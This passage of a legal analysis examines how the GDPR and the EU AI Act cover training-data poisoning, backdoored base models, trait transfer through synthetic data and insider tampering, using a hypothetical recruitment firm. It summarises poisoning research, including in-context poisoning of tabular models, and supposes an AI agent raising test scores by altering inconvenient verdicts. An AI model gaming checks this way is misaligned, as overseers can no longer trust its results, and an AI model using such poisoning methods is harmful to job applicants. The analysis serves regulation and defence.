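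A model can memorise personal data from its training set, so its weights may contain that data in some form, and tampering with them might count as altering personal data. This argument works in principle, but an authority would have to show that the tampering changed information about an identifiable person. A backdoor triggered by a misspelling could leave all of that information intact.

### Edited records and invented pages

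Suppose an attacker has two ways to make Kandidat's system favour people with the worthless certificate, and both produce exactly the same bias. The attacker could break into Kandidat's storage and edit the records of 250 real applicants, so that recruiters appear to have hired everyone who held the certificate. Or the attacker could publish 250 invented career-advice pages that recommend the certificate without naming anyone, then wait for Kandidat to scrape them.

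| GDPR duty | Edited records | Invented pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct inaccurate personal data | Yes | No |
| Protect the data with appropriate security | Yes | Only on a broad reading of Article 32 |
| Document a personal data breach | Yes | No |
| Notify the authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach | Yes, unless a risk to people is unlikely | No |
| Tell the people whose data the breach affected | Yes, if the risk is high | No |
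| Consider the attack in an impact assessment | Yes | Yes, if the assessment covers the ranking of applicants |

The invented pages do not count as a breach because nobody broke into anything and every CV in Kandidat's files is still correct. If the pages attributed a made-up quotation to a real recruiter, the accuracy principle would apply to that quotation. But the effect on the model might be the same, and removing the recruiter's name would satisfy the GDPR without removing the bias.

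Even for the edited records, the duties do not address most of the harm. Kandidat may have to tell the 250 people whose records the attacker changed, but most of them lose nothing. The attack mainly harms future applicants without the certificate, whose data nobody has touched. Correcting the records also leaves the model unchanged, because it has already been trained on the false entries. Kandidat would have to retrain the model to remove the bias, and neither the accuracy principle nor the breach rules expressly require that.

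### Synthetic data that identifies no one

In Kandidat's third case, the synthetic interviews pass on a preference for unbroken careers. If the interviews describe fictional people, and nobody could link them to real people, they are not personal data, so the accuracy principle does not apply to them and there is no personal data breach to report. If Kandidat trained a model on these interviews alone, the GDPR would not apply to the training.

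The GDPR applies again when an employer uses the system on real applicants. The most useful provision is then the fairness principle in Article 5(1)(a), which people rarely connect with training data security. The EDPS interprets the equivalent principle for EU institutions as a duty to identify, measure and mitigate bias. It would not matter whether the bias came from an attacker, an old prejudice in the CVs or another model's preferences. An employer whose system marked down parents returning to work could therefore be in breach even if nobody had poisoned the training data.

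But the employer has to find the bias first. The EDPS recommends regular audits that compare a system's performance across demographic groups. An audit by sex or age might pick up part of the effect, since more women than men take long career breaks. Auditors would see the effect clearly only if they thought to compare people with and without a break.

The GDPR also gives companies a reason to use more synthetic data. Under the principle of data minimisation, a controller may use only the personal data it needs. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, reasons in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a company relying on its "legitimate interests" does not need personal data if a model trained without it would serve the purpose just as well. A company that switches to synthetic data for this reason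 may increase its exposure to trait transfer.

### What the regulators recommend

The EDPB's opinion is the most authoritative recent guidance, and it does not mention poisoning or backdoors. The Irish authority had asked when a model counts as anonymous, when companies can rely on legitimate interests, and what happens if a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data. The opinion covers only models trained on personal data, and it expressly does not analyse Articles 25 and 35.

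The EDPB discusses only attacks that extract personal data from a model. Its examples of attacks to test for include membership inference (working out whether a particular person's data was in the training set) and regurgitation, where the model repeats its training data. One footnote cites an earlier edition of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which describes poisoning at length, but cites it as research on extracting training data. The EDPB mentions synthetic data once, as an alternative to personal data.

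The opinion is also relevant to companies that build on someone else's model, as Kandidat does in the second case. If the model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects the company using it to check whether the developer obtained that data lawfully, by looking at the source of the data and at any finding of infringement by an authority or court. A backdoored model could easily pass this check, because a developer can obtain its data lawfully and still publish weights that someone has tampered with.

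The EDPS directly addresses both data poisoning, including attacks meant to change a model's behaviour, and model poisoning. It says that if someone compromises the integrity of training data, the system may malfunction and the incident may be a personal data breach. However, its definition of data poisoning refers to a "training personal dataset", which covers the edited records but does not clearly cover the invented pages.

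Some of the measures the EDPS recommends would help Kandidat. It advises institutions that buy an AI system to ask how the provider protected the model's integrity during development, which is the right question in the second case. It also recommends documenting where training data came from. Encryption, another of its measures, protects stored files from intruders but doesn't help if a page was already false when Kandidat collected it. The EDPS also suggests checking samples of the data against a quality threshold, but spot checks work poorly on large datasets.

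The guidance treats synthetic data as a way to protect confidentiality. The EDPS warns that synthetic data "may introduce additional challenges", but the specific danger it names is membership inference, another privacy attack. The guidance does not mention backdoors or traits passing between models. It is addressed to EU institutions, which have their own data protection regulation, so it does not bind Kandidat. Its reasoning should still apply, because the principles are nearly identical.

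France's data protection authority, CNIL, goes furthest. Its *Ensuring the security of an AI system's development* (2026) applies Article 32 to AI development, including fine-tuning, and makes the "performance and integrity of the system" a security objective alongside data confidentiality. CNIL recommends checking training data regularly for poisoning attempts. It also warns that models from collaborative platforms can contain backdoors or cause unexpected behaviour, citing a security study of the image recognition model YOLOv7.

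CNIL recommends logging every change to a dataset and recording which version each model was trained on. These records would be particularly useful in Kandidat's fourth case. If an engineer altered the verdicts on applicants from one university, Kandidat could find the change, see who made it and identify the models it affected.

The advice works less well for a backdoor in a downloaded model. CNIL recommends file formats such as safetensors, which make it harder to hide malicious code in a model file. But the backdoor in Kandidat's second case is in the weights, and a safetensors file can store poisoned weights. CNIL also suggests hashing, which produces a short fingerprint of a file. Kandidat could detect later tampering by comparing its copy's fingerprint with one published by the original developer, but a match would not rule out poisoning during the original training.

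CNIL's treatment of integrity covers attacks but also lists unreliable data and flaws in testing among the causes of harm. It could therefore cover a trait that synthetic data passes on by accident. CNIL does not mention that possibility, though, and recommends synthetic data as a safeguard where real data is unnecessary, for example in security tests and some audits. It also describes its measures as indicative, so a company can omit any measure it judges unnecessary for its own risks.

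### Enforcement

None of these three publications cites an enforcement decision about corrupted training data. This is only weak evidence that no such decision exists, because national authorities do not publish all their decisions. But it means companies have no leading case showing how an authority would apply Article 32 to a poisoned model.

There are likely to be few cases, because authorities learn about security failures largely from breach notifications and complaints. A company that scrapes invented pages has no breach to notify, and may not know that anything is wrong. A rejected applicant cannot see that the system favours a certificate. An authority is more likely to learn of the edited records, if Kandidat discovers the intrusion.

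An authority that found a violation of Articles 25, 32 or 35 could fine the company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits double for violations of the basic principles in Article 5. The EDPB considers that authorities can also order a company to erase a dataset or the model itself, if that is proportionate, but its discussion concerns developers who had no legal basis for using personal data. Kandidat was entitled to use its CVs before the attacker edited them, so an authority would have to base a similar order on a failure of security or fairness.

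### How far a technology-neutral law can stretch

There is a good case that the GDPR already covers poisoning. The regulation is deliberately technology-neutral, so the absence of the word "poisoning" proves little. It does not mention ransomware either, yet Article 32 plainly requires protection against it. Article 32 also refers to the integrity of processing systems, not only of data, which seems to fit a poisoned model well. CNIL's recommendations show that at least one authority already reads the article this way.

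Controllers must also consider risks beyond privacy. The EDPB mentions discrimination and gives the example of AI that pre-selects job applications, which can affect people's right to work. Under a recital on profiling, controllers should minimise the risk of errors and prevent discriminatory effects. Large scraped datasets almost always contain some personal data, so few developers can avoid the GDPR by claiming that their data contains none.

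This argument is convincing for a system like Kandidat's. Ranking applicants means processing personal data, and a hidden preference can deny someone a job. An employer that never asked where the system came from would struggle to show that its security was appropriate, even if the poison contained no personal data.

This does not mean that the GDPR protects behavioural integrity in general. Graf and colleagues shifted a model's preference towards Citroën, which would disadvantage Renault but hardly affect anyone's data protection rights. A backdoored coding model that inserts security flaws might harm nobody until an attacker exploits them, and the victim could be a factory with no personal data at stake. In such cases the GDPR would apply, if at all, only because the training set happened to contain unrelated personal data.

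Another weakness is that most duties concerning the finished system fall on the employer, which may have neither the training data nor the weights. The employer can ask Kandidat questions, as the EDPS advises institutions to do, and refuse to buy if the answers are poor. But Kandidat may know little about its base model.

Article 32 also requires measures appropriate to the risk rather than a guaranteed result. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach does not in itself prove that security was inadequate, although the controller has to show that its security was appropriate. So a company that followed all of CNIL's advice could sell a system with a backdoor and still have complied with the GDPR.

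### The proposed amendments

The GDPR may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending several digital laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) that negotiations between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament has a position too.

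The European Parliament may take a while to agree on changes to data protection law. *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, compares members of the Parliament based on an analysis of more than 1,000 proposed amendments to the GDPR and the EU's online privacy rules. *Digital Omnibus*, an undated article by the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the Parliament's talks had paused because of divisions within its largest group, the EPP.

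The dispute over what counts as personal data matters most for poisoning. The Commission proposed that information should not always count as personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. White reports that the governments rejected this and kept the existing definition. Under the Commission's version, a company that received CVs with codes in place of names could more easily argue that they were not personal data in its hands. If the company was right, Article 32 would no longer require it to protect those CVs from alteration.

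The Commission also wants to require controllers to notify authorities only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, and to extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. Authorities would then probably hear about fewer cases of edited training records.

The governments' position would also make it easier to use personal data for AI training. It would allow some use of sensitive data with new safeguards, separately from the AI Act's Article 4a on detecting bias. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection", 2026) criticises the plan for weakening privacy. The plan would change little for behavioural integrity, because the amendments White describes concern which data companies may train on, and none would require a company to check how the data affects a model.

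### "Data governance" in other EU laws

Three other EU laws refer to data governance or data quality, but they mainly aim to help people share and reuse data. The Data Governance Act of 2022 sets conditions for reusing protected public-sector data and rules for intermediaries that arrange data sharing. The Data Act of 2023 gives users of connected products, such as cars and farm machinery, access to the data those products generate. It also requires participants who offer data in data spaces (shared systems for exchanging data) to describe its quality and how they collected it. The European Health Data Space regulation of 2025 defines data quality as how suitable health data is for its intended use. It creates a quality label that covers completeness, accuracy and provenance, among other things, and allows researchers and companies to apply for health data to train AI. A provenance record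 could help a developer trace a poisoned dataset, but a model trained on hospital records with a good label could still develop an unwanted tendency from them.

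## The AI Act's text on high-risk systems

Unlike the GDPR and the data-sharing laws, the AI Act mentions data poisoning by name, in Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 10, on data governance, does not use the term. Article 9 requires providers to run a risk management system. Kandidat's product will have to comply with all three articles from December 2027.

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, which four raters sorted. Only 27 directly addressed a risk specific to AI, such as biased data. Another 40 required providers to set up a process, and 20 required them to document something. The researchers derived a list of 40 risk sources from the 27 and some borderline requirements. The list includes data poisoning and model poisoning but not emergent behaviour. All four raters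 worked in AI engineering or research at the same institution, so the list is better evidence of how practitioners will read the Act than of how a court would.

### What Article 10 requires

Under Article 10(1), a provider that trains a model must develop its system using training, validation and testing data that meet certain quality criteria. Validation data helps the developer choose settings, and testing data measures how well the finished system works. Paragraph 2 lists what the provider's data governance must cover:

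- design choices (point a);
- how the provider collected the data and where it came from (b);
- preparation, such as labelling, cleaning and updating (c);
- assumptions about what the data measures (d);
- whether enough suitable data is available (e);
- an examination for possible biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination (f), and measures against them (g);
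- gaps or shortcomings in the data that prevent compliance with the Act, and how to address them (h).

Point (b) is probably the most useful against poisoning. Kandidat would have to know which websites its career advice came from. The obvious "origin" of the synthetic interviews is the model that wrote them. But the Act does not require providers to reject data whose origin they cannot verify.

Under the quality criteria in paragraph 3, the data must be relevant and adequately represent the cases the system will deal with. It must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". All these criteria apply "in view of the intended purpose" of the system. A provider can meet them with each dataset separately or with several in combination. This option suits representativeness, since a French dataset and a German one can together cover both countries. It is less suitable for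 hidden effects, because a provider that checked each dataset separately would have missed the backdoor that Clarke and colleagues created by mixing poisoned data with clean data.

Paragraph 4 requires data suited to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of the system. "Behavioural" here describes the setting, not the model's behaviour.

Under paragraph 6, Article 10 applies only to testing data if a provider develops a system without training a model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank on a compliance checklist for CV screening. Their example uses another company's language model without further training, so the checklist's questions on Article 10 concern testing data. If Kandidat did the same, it would not have to examine any training data under Article 10.

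Kandidat fine-tunes its model, so its fine-tuning data must meet the criteria. It is unclear whether Article 10 also covers the data used to train the base model it downloaded. Kandidat arguably develops its system using that data too, but it cannot examine it.

### Poisoned documents as "errors"

The Act does not define "error". On a narrow reading, an error is a mismatch between a record and the thing it records, such as a wrong date or a mislabelled photograph. The verdicts the insider altered are errors in this sense, because the file now contains decisions the recruiter never made. The certificate seller's pages are harder to classify as errors, because Kandidat copied them faithfully and calling a certificate impressive is an opinion.

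The broad reading relies on the words "in view of the intended purpose". On this reading, data contains an error if training on it makes the system worse at its intended purpose, as training on the certificate pages does. Recital 67 somewhat supports this reading, because it mentions outside services that verify "data set integrity" as a way of meeting the data governance requirements.

The narrow reading seems more likely. The legislators dealt with manipulated training data separately in Article 15(5), which they would have had less reason to do if every poisoned document already counted as an error. Schnitzer and colleagues also trace "erroneous data" to Article 10(3) and "data poisoning" to Article 15(5). This evidence isn't conclusive, because product laws often contain overlapping requirements.

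The choice of reading matters little for crude poison, because pages of gibberish are irrelevant to recruitment whether or not they count as errors, and ordinary cleaning should remove most of them. The choice matters more for well-written poisoned text that looks like normal career advice. Even then, the phrase "to the best extent possible" would probably excuse a provider that took reasonable care and missed 250 poisoned documents among 100 million.

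### Hidden traits as "shortcomings"

The synthetic interviews in the third case describe fictional people, so they contain no real facts to get wrong. Point (h), on gaps and shortcomings, seems more likely to apply. On a broad reading, a dataset has a shortcoming if it makes the system behave unlawfully, even if no one can see the cause in the text. On a narrow reading, "shortcomings" refers to something the data lacks, such as enough older applicants, because the word appears next to "gaps".

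The broad reading is also circular. A shortcoming counts only if it prevents compliance with the Act, so another provision must already make the trait a problem. The rules on bias can do this for the preference for unbroken careers, which would disadvantage more women than men and so could amount to indirect sex discrimination. But if the interviews had passed on a preference for applicants who list their hobbies, it would be difficult to find any provision that the system violated.

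Whether the provider finds bias also depends on how it looks. Kandidat would find nothing by reading the interviews, but it might find the preference by training a trial model and comparing the scores of CVs that differ only in a career break. Punzi and colleagues suggest a similar check, an ablation test, which removes one attribute from a CV and measures how the score changes. Article 10 requires practices "appropriate for the intended purpose", which could justify such a test for recruitment software, but it does not expressly require providers to test how the data affects a model. Such a test also detects bias only in attributes that somebody thinks to vary.

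### Attacks under Article 15(5)

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It also requires measures, "where appropriate", to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attempts to manipulate training data (data poisoning) or "pre-trained components used in training" (model poisoning). These measures must also address inputs designed to make a model fail, attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws".

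The Act defines none of the five verbs, but most of them are easy to apply to Kandidat:

- **Prevent:** collect career advice only from publishers it knows, and limit who can edit the training files.
- **Detect:** filter the data and search the trained model for triggers.
- **Respond:** stop using suspect data and warn the employers who use the system.
- **Resolve:** remove the effect of the attack, usually by retraining.
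- **Control for:** a plausible meaning is to limit the damage from attacks that Kandidat cannot rule out, for example by comparing its rankings with those of an independently trained model.

The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, was weaker than the final text. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) quotes the draft, which required measures only to "prevent and control for" attacks and did not mention model poisoning. The final text adds detection, response and repair, and it names model poisoning, which covers the backdoored model in Kandidat's second case. It keeps the draft's reference to unauthorised third parties.

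"Where appropriate" allows a provider to leave out measures that its risks do not call for. A manufacturer that trains a model only on readings from its own sensors has little reason to filter out planted web pages. Kandidat scrapes the web and downloads its base model, so it could hardly argue that measures against poisoning were unnecessary. It would have a better defence if it had searched for backdoors with good methods and missed one.

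The definition of model poisoning has a small gap. The words "used in training" clearly cover a base model that Kandidat fine-tunes, but they are a poorer fit for a model that a provider uses without further training, as in Punzi and colleagues' example. The general rule at the start of the paragraph should still cover a backdoor in such a model, as long as a third party planted it.

### Attackers and accidents

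Accidental trait transfer does not fit Article 15(5), because nobody is attempting to alter the system. Recital 76, which explains the cybersecurity requirements, is even narrower and refers to "malicious third parties". Article 15(5) would apply if a competitor had deliberately used a biased model to write the interviews and then sold them to Kandidat, even if the interviews and the resulting rankings were the same as in the accidental case. Whether the provider has to guard against this trait under Article 15(5) therefore depends on the intentions of whoever produced the interviews, whom the provider may not know.

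The first case raises the same difficulty. It is an attack because the certificate seller published the pages to influence AI systems. If the seller had only wanted to impress human readers and Kandidat's crawler had happened to collect the pages, the seller would not have been trying to alter Kandidat's system. Much of the state media that Waight and colleagues found in training data was probably also published for human readers and collected incidentally.

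The rule concerns altering an AI system, which Kandidat never authorised the seller to do. The seller would therefore have a weak argument in also claiming that nobody needs authorisation to publish on their own website.

The best argument that Article 15(5) covers trait transfer is its phrase "model flaws". A hidden preference is plainly a flaw, and flaws can arise without an attacker. But the phrase appears in a list of security vulnerabilities, under a rule about outsiders who exploit them. Schnitzer and colleagues list this risk as "exploitation of model flaws", which also implies an attacker. On that reading, the preference for unbroken careers would fall under Article 15(5) only when someone could exploit it, such as a careers consultant who discovers it and tells clients to hide their career breaks.

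### Insiders

The engineer in the fourth case is attacking the system on purpose but may not be a "third party", a term the AI Act does not define. The GDPR's definition excludes people authorised to process data under the controller's direct authority. If a court borrowed that definition, an engineer with permission to edit the verdicts might not count as a third party, while a sales colleague who guessed the password probably would. An engineer who sabotages the data is arguably no longer acting under Kandidat's authority, but the text doesn't settle this.

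The sentence on data poisoning does not specify who carries out the attack, so on its own it covers insiders. This reading is sensible in practice because access controls and change logs work against both employees and intruders. But the provision's opening sentence and Recital 76 both refer to third parties, so Kandidat could argue that the whole provision is limited to them.

Article 10 applies more clearly, because false verdicts are errors under any interpretation. However, it is meant to ensure good data, and it does not expressly require a provider to restrict who can edit the files.

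An AI agent that changes the verdicts is not a party in law. If an outsider hijacked it, for example through instructions hidden on a web page, the outsider would be the third party and Article 15(5) would apply. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, warn that hijacked agents inside AI companies could effectively become trusted insiders. If Kandidat had instead asked the agent to improve the system's test results, and the agent did so by changing inconvenient verdicts, no outsider would be involved. Kandidat's duties would then come from Article 10 and the general rules on robustness and risk management.

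### Robustness without an attacker

Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) reads this paragraph as covering unintentional causes and Article 15(5) as covering intentional attacks, and notes that the Cybersecurity Act does not make this distinction. If this reading is right, accidental trait transfer falls under Article 15(4).

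Read generously, that paragraph could come close to a rule on behavioural integrity. Recital 75 describes robustness as resilience to "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" that may result from limitations within a system. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) goes further and interprets Article 15 as requiring safeguards that let providers detect and mitigate any deviation from intended operation.

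However, the practical examples are poorly suited to hidden traits. Article 15(4) lists backups and fail-safe plans as options, but a backup copy of Kandidat's system would have the same preference. The tests listed in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* include extreme loads, checks for changes in incoming data, and deliberately introduced faults. These tests are designed to find systems that break down or respond badly to change, but a learned preference can be perfectly stable.

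Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that Article 15(4) treats robustness mainly as resilience to technical faults, and that changes in an AI agent's objectives, or unintended ways of pursuing them, remain largely out of scope. They write about agents, but the criticism also applies to a ranking system that runs without faults but ranks the wrong people highly. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds that the definition of robustness and the related provisions are not specific enough, so their effect will depend heavily on the technical standards.

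Article 15(4) also has a rule on feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. It applies only to systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes an early draft that already had this limit. Kandidat's system stops learning before its release, and the biased interviews came from a different model. If Kandidat retrained the system every month on its own rankings, the rule could apply to that loop, but it would not cover the original transfer.

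The accuracy requirement does not fill the gap either. Gardhouse and colleagues note that accuracy requires a clear standard of correctness, which many tasks lack. There is no objectively correct ranking of job applicants, so Kandidat would probably measure how often its system agrees with past recruiters. If the engineer had altered the verdicts in both the training files and the test files, the biased system would score well.

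### Risk management under Article 9

Article 9 has the widest scope. A provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and take measures against them, throughout the system's life. This duty applies even if the risk does not come from an attacker and is not visible in the data. Cloud and colleagues described trait transfer in 2025, so a company that trains on synthetic interviews would struggle to call that risk unforeseeable.

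This makes Article 9 the best basis for a duty to deal with Kandidat's third case. Its main weakness is how much it leaves to the provider. Schnitzer and colleagues classified all 18 requirements they found in the article as procedural, and they conclude that, by design, the Act leaves providers to identify the specific risks. Although a careful provider would therefore test for trait transfer, a careless provider's risk file could look in order without mentioning it.

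Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this leaves out harms from emergent behaviour that providers did not anticipate. The limit is less of a problem for trait transfer, because Kandidat has practical ways to address it. It could use fewer interviews, get them from more than one model, or test the finished system with matched CVs.

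The article also requires testing to ensure that a system performs consistently for its intended purpose, using measures and thresholds the provider sets in advance. A backdoored system will usually pass unless a test happens to contain the trigger.

The table applies these provisions to Kandidat's four cases.

| Case | Article 10: data | Article 15(5): attacks | Articles 9 and 15(4): risk and robustness |
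| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Planted web pages | Only if misleading text counts as an error | Yes, if the author meant to influence AI systems | Article 9 covers foreseeable harm to applicants' rights |
| 2. Backdoored base model | Doubtful, since Kandidat cannot see the original data | Yes, as model poisoning | Article 9 applies, but ordinary tests may miss the trigger |
| 3. Trait in synthetic interviews | Partly, as a possible source of discrimination | Probably not | Article 9 applies if the risk is foreseeable; Article 15(4) only on a broad reading |
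| 4. Altered verdicts | Yes, as errors | Unclear for the engineer; for an AI agent, clear only if an outsider hijacked it | Article 9 applies to both |

### Data supplied at run time

Some AI systems learn from examples they receive only when they make a prediction. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) tested two such models for tabular data. The models read up to 2,400 rows of past cases with known outcomes and predict the outcome of a new case, without training on the task.

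The attack replaced one of the past cases with an exact copy of the new case, but with the wrong outcome. Across 30 public datasets, this single row reversed an average of 53% of one model's previously correct predictions and 65% of the other's. Three such rows reversed almost all of them. Copies with the correct outcome had almost no effect, so the false outcome was responsible. The models' other predictions hardly changed, so monitoring overall performance would not reveal the attack. A simple check for exact duplicates found every planted row, but it would miss a row that was only similar.

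Suppose Kandidat's system compared each applicant with a live table of earlier applicants. Someone with access to the table could add a copy of a friend's CV marked "hired", wait for the ranking, and delete the row. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a model's learnable parameters, and input data as data on the basis of which a system produces an output. Alparslan places the example rows somewhere between the two and leaves the legal question open.

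Under a literal reading of the definitions, the table is input data because it does not change the model's weights. Article 10 would then not cover it, because that article applies only to training, validation and testing data. Article 15(5) would still apply, since its general rule covers any attempt by an outsider to alter a system's outputs. Article 26 requires deployers (the organisations that use the system) to ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, but only to the extent that they control that data. The article does not mention errors. The same gap affects chatbots that retrieve web pages while answering, as in the Pravda case.

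### Repairing the data and repairing the model

Under the AI Act, as under the GDPR, a provider that corrects its training data still has a model trained on the faulty data. In *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) interpret Article 10 as a requirement on datasets, so that changing the model cannot cure a violation. They ask whether a provider that repairs the data must also remove the faulty data's effect from the model, and call on lawmakers or courts to clarify this.

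The Act's wording suggests that a provider who finds faults in its training data after training must address the trained system as well as the data. Article 10(1) covers the data used to develop a system, and correcting a file afterwards does not change what the system learned from. Article 20 requires providers to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system if they have reason to believe it does not conform. For attacks, the word "resolve" in Article 15(5) also supports this reading. A provider could reply that its data was as free of errors as possible when it trained the model, and that a later discovery does not make the original work unlawful. It would still have to deal with the newly known risk under Article 9.

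Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, ideally without the cost of starting again. Marino and colleagues give a formal definition. Let R be a model trained from scratch on only the good data, and U a model that has unlearned the bad data. Training involves chance, so the definition compares probabilities. For every set B of possible models, it requires

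P(U ∈ B) ≤ e^ε P(R ∈ B) + δ

and the same inequality with U and R swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures produce every possible model with the same probability, and the bad data has left no trace. Larger values allow a larger difference.

Nobody can check this directly for a large model, because it would take too many training runs. Developers test the model's behaviour instead, for example by checking whether a known trigger still works. Marino and colleagues report that current unlearning methods mostly fail against data poisoning. One reason is that the developer first has to find the poisoned examples, which may look just like clean ones.

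Kandidat's third case would be easier to repair, because the company knows which files are synthetic interviews. It could fine-tune the original base model again without them. In the second case it has no poisoned data to remove, so the safest repair would be to start again from a different base model.

### What changed in 2026

The European Union's amendments of July 2026 changed the rules on bias more than the rules on integrity. Article 10(5) used to allow providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. The amendments moved its rules to a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems, as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Anyone who relies on Article 4a must secure the data, keep it from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias. The article allows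 the newly included groups to use sensitive data for this purpose but expressly does not require them to look for bias.

Article 4a can help companies find some hidden traits. If synthetic interviews had given Kandidat's system a preference based on ethnicity, the article would let Kandidat use data on ethnicity to find it, whatever the cause. Kandidat would not need this permission to test how the system treats career breaks, because neither a career break nor a person's sex normally counts legally as sensitive data. The deletion rule could be awkward for a company that retrains often, because it must delete the data once it has corrected one bias, and the next batch of synthetic interviews may introduce another.

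The changes to Article 25 are more relevant to model poisoning. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The amended text expressly includes suppliers of an "AI model". Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. If Kandidat's open-weight model is a general-purpose AI model, Kandidat needs a written agreement with the model's developer, even though that developer may be exempt from the separate duty to supply documentation.

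This seems unworkable for a model that thousands of companies download without contacting the developer. Even a good agreement would not protect Kandidat from an altered copy uploaded by an impostor unless it gave Kandidat a way to verify the file. Punzi and colleagues add that model developers have more technical knowledge and bargaining power than the companies that build on their models, and can refuse to disclose trade secrets.

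Article 25(2) covers companies that turn someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must now supply adequate technical documentation, disclose "known limitations and failure modes" and give targeted access for testing, where the new provider needs these to comply. Such access could help the new provider find a backdoor, but the original provider cannot disclose a failure mode it does not know about. The original provider can also avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Kandidat would not benefit from the article because it started from a model, not a finished system.

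The legislators gave bias correction its own article and a recital that calls it a substantial public interest. They left Articles 9 and 15 unchanged, including the reference to unauthorised third parties, about a year after researchers had described trait transfer. This does not prove that they thought integrity was unimportant, since the amendments were meant to simplify the Act. Bias correction also needed a specific legal basis because data protection law normally prohibits the use of sensitive data, whereas no law prohibits a company from testing its own model for backdoors.

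However, the same amendments ban AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, whether or not an attacker caused the behaviour. Even when the provider never intended this use, the ban applies if the system's design or training makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken adequate safety measures. The Act has no equivalent rule for a recruitment system that learns to reject parents returning to work.

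## The AI Act and the Code of Practice on general-purpose models

Kandidat controls its CVs, career-advice pages and interviews, but most of the data behind its system went into the base model, and Kandidat never saw it. Text that an attacker plants on the web usually enters during base model training, which is also when developers train new models on large amounts of text from existing ones. Articles 9, 10 and 15 do not apply at that stage because no high-risk system exists yet.

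A fault in a base model also spreads further than one in Kandidat's own files, because every company that builds on the model could inherit it. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a crude backdoor.

The AI Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, which apply regardless of how other companies later use the models. Most of these developers must document their training data. Those whose models pose systemic risk must also test the models and protect them from attack.

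### What developers must document

The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists four duties. A developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The article does not expressly require developers to keep poisoned data out of the training content.

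*Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets the minimum content of the technical documentation, which includes the type and provenance of the data, the number of data points, and how the developer obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered them. The developer must also describe its methods for finding biases and "all other measures to detect the unsuitability of data sources".

Annex XI's wording on unsuitable sources could cover measures against poisoning, since a website that plants false text for AI developers to collect is clearly an unsuitable source. But the annex only lists things to describe. Its item on data applies "where applicable", so a developer that never looked for poison could arguably omit such measures and still have complete documentation. The wording also concerns whole sources, while Graf and colleagues showed that an attacker could use the comment section of an otherwise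 respectable site.

Authorities see this documentation only if they request it. They might learn from it that a developer had scraped forums with hardly any filtering, which would be a useful warning, but they would not see the poisoned documents themselves. Annex XI does not mention synthetic data, although a proper account of such data's provenance should include the model that generated it.

### The public summary of training data

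Developers must use a fixed template for the public summary. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning. It excludes web pages that a model retrieves while answering, unless the model also learns from them.

The Commission designed the summary mainly to help people exercise their rights, especially copyright holders and people whose personal data a developer has used. It also hopes the summary will help researchers study a model's risks and help companies judge how diverse the data is. The Commission does not list security among the summary's purposes.

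Developers must name every large public dataset they used. For text they scraped themselves, they must list the top 10% of internet domains, ranked by how much content came from each. Small and medium-sized companies list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

A developer that scraped a million domains would publish a list of 100,000, and the list would not distinguish the certificate seller's site from an honest careers site. An attacker who spread the pages over many tiny sites would probably stay off the list, and if the attacker planted comments on a newspaper's site, the list would show only the newspaper's domain. If the developer used a copy of Common Crawl instead, it would not have to list any domains for that data, because the template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset.

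The summary is more informative about synthetic data. A developer must disclose whether it trained the model on another model's output. If so, it must name any general-purpose models on the market whose output it used, link to their summaries where possible, and give some information about any other models. Separately, the developer must name any existing model it started from.

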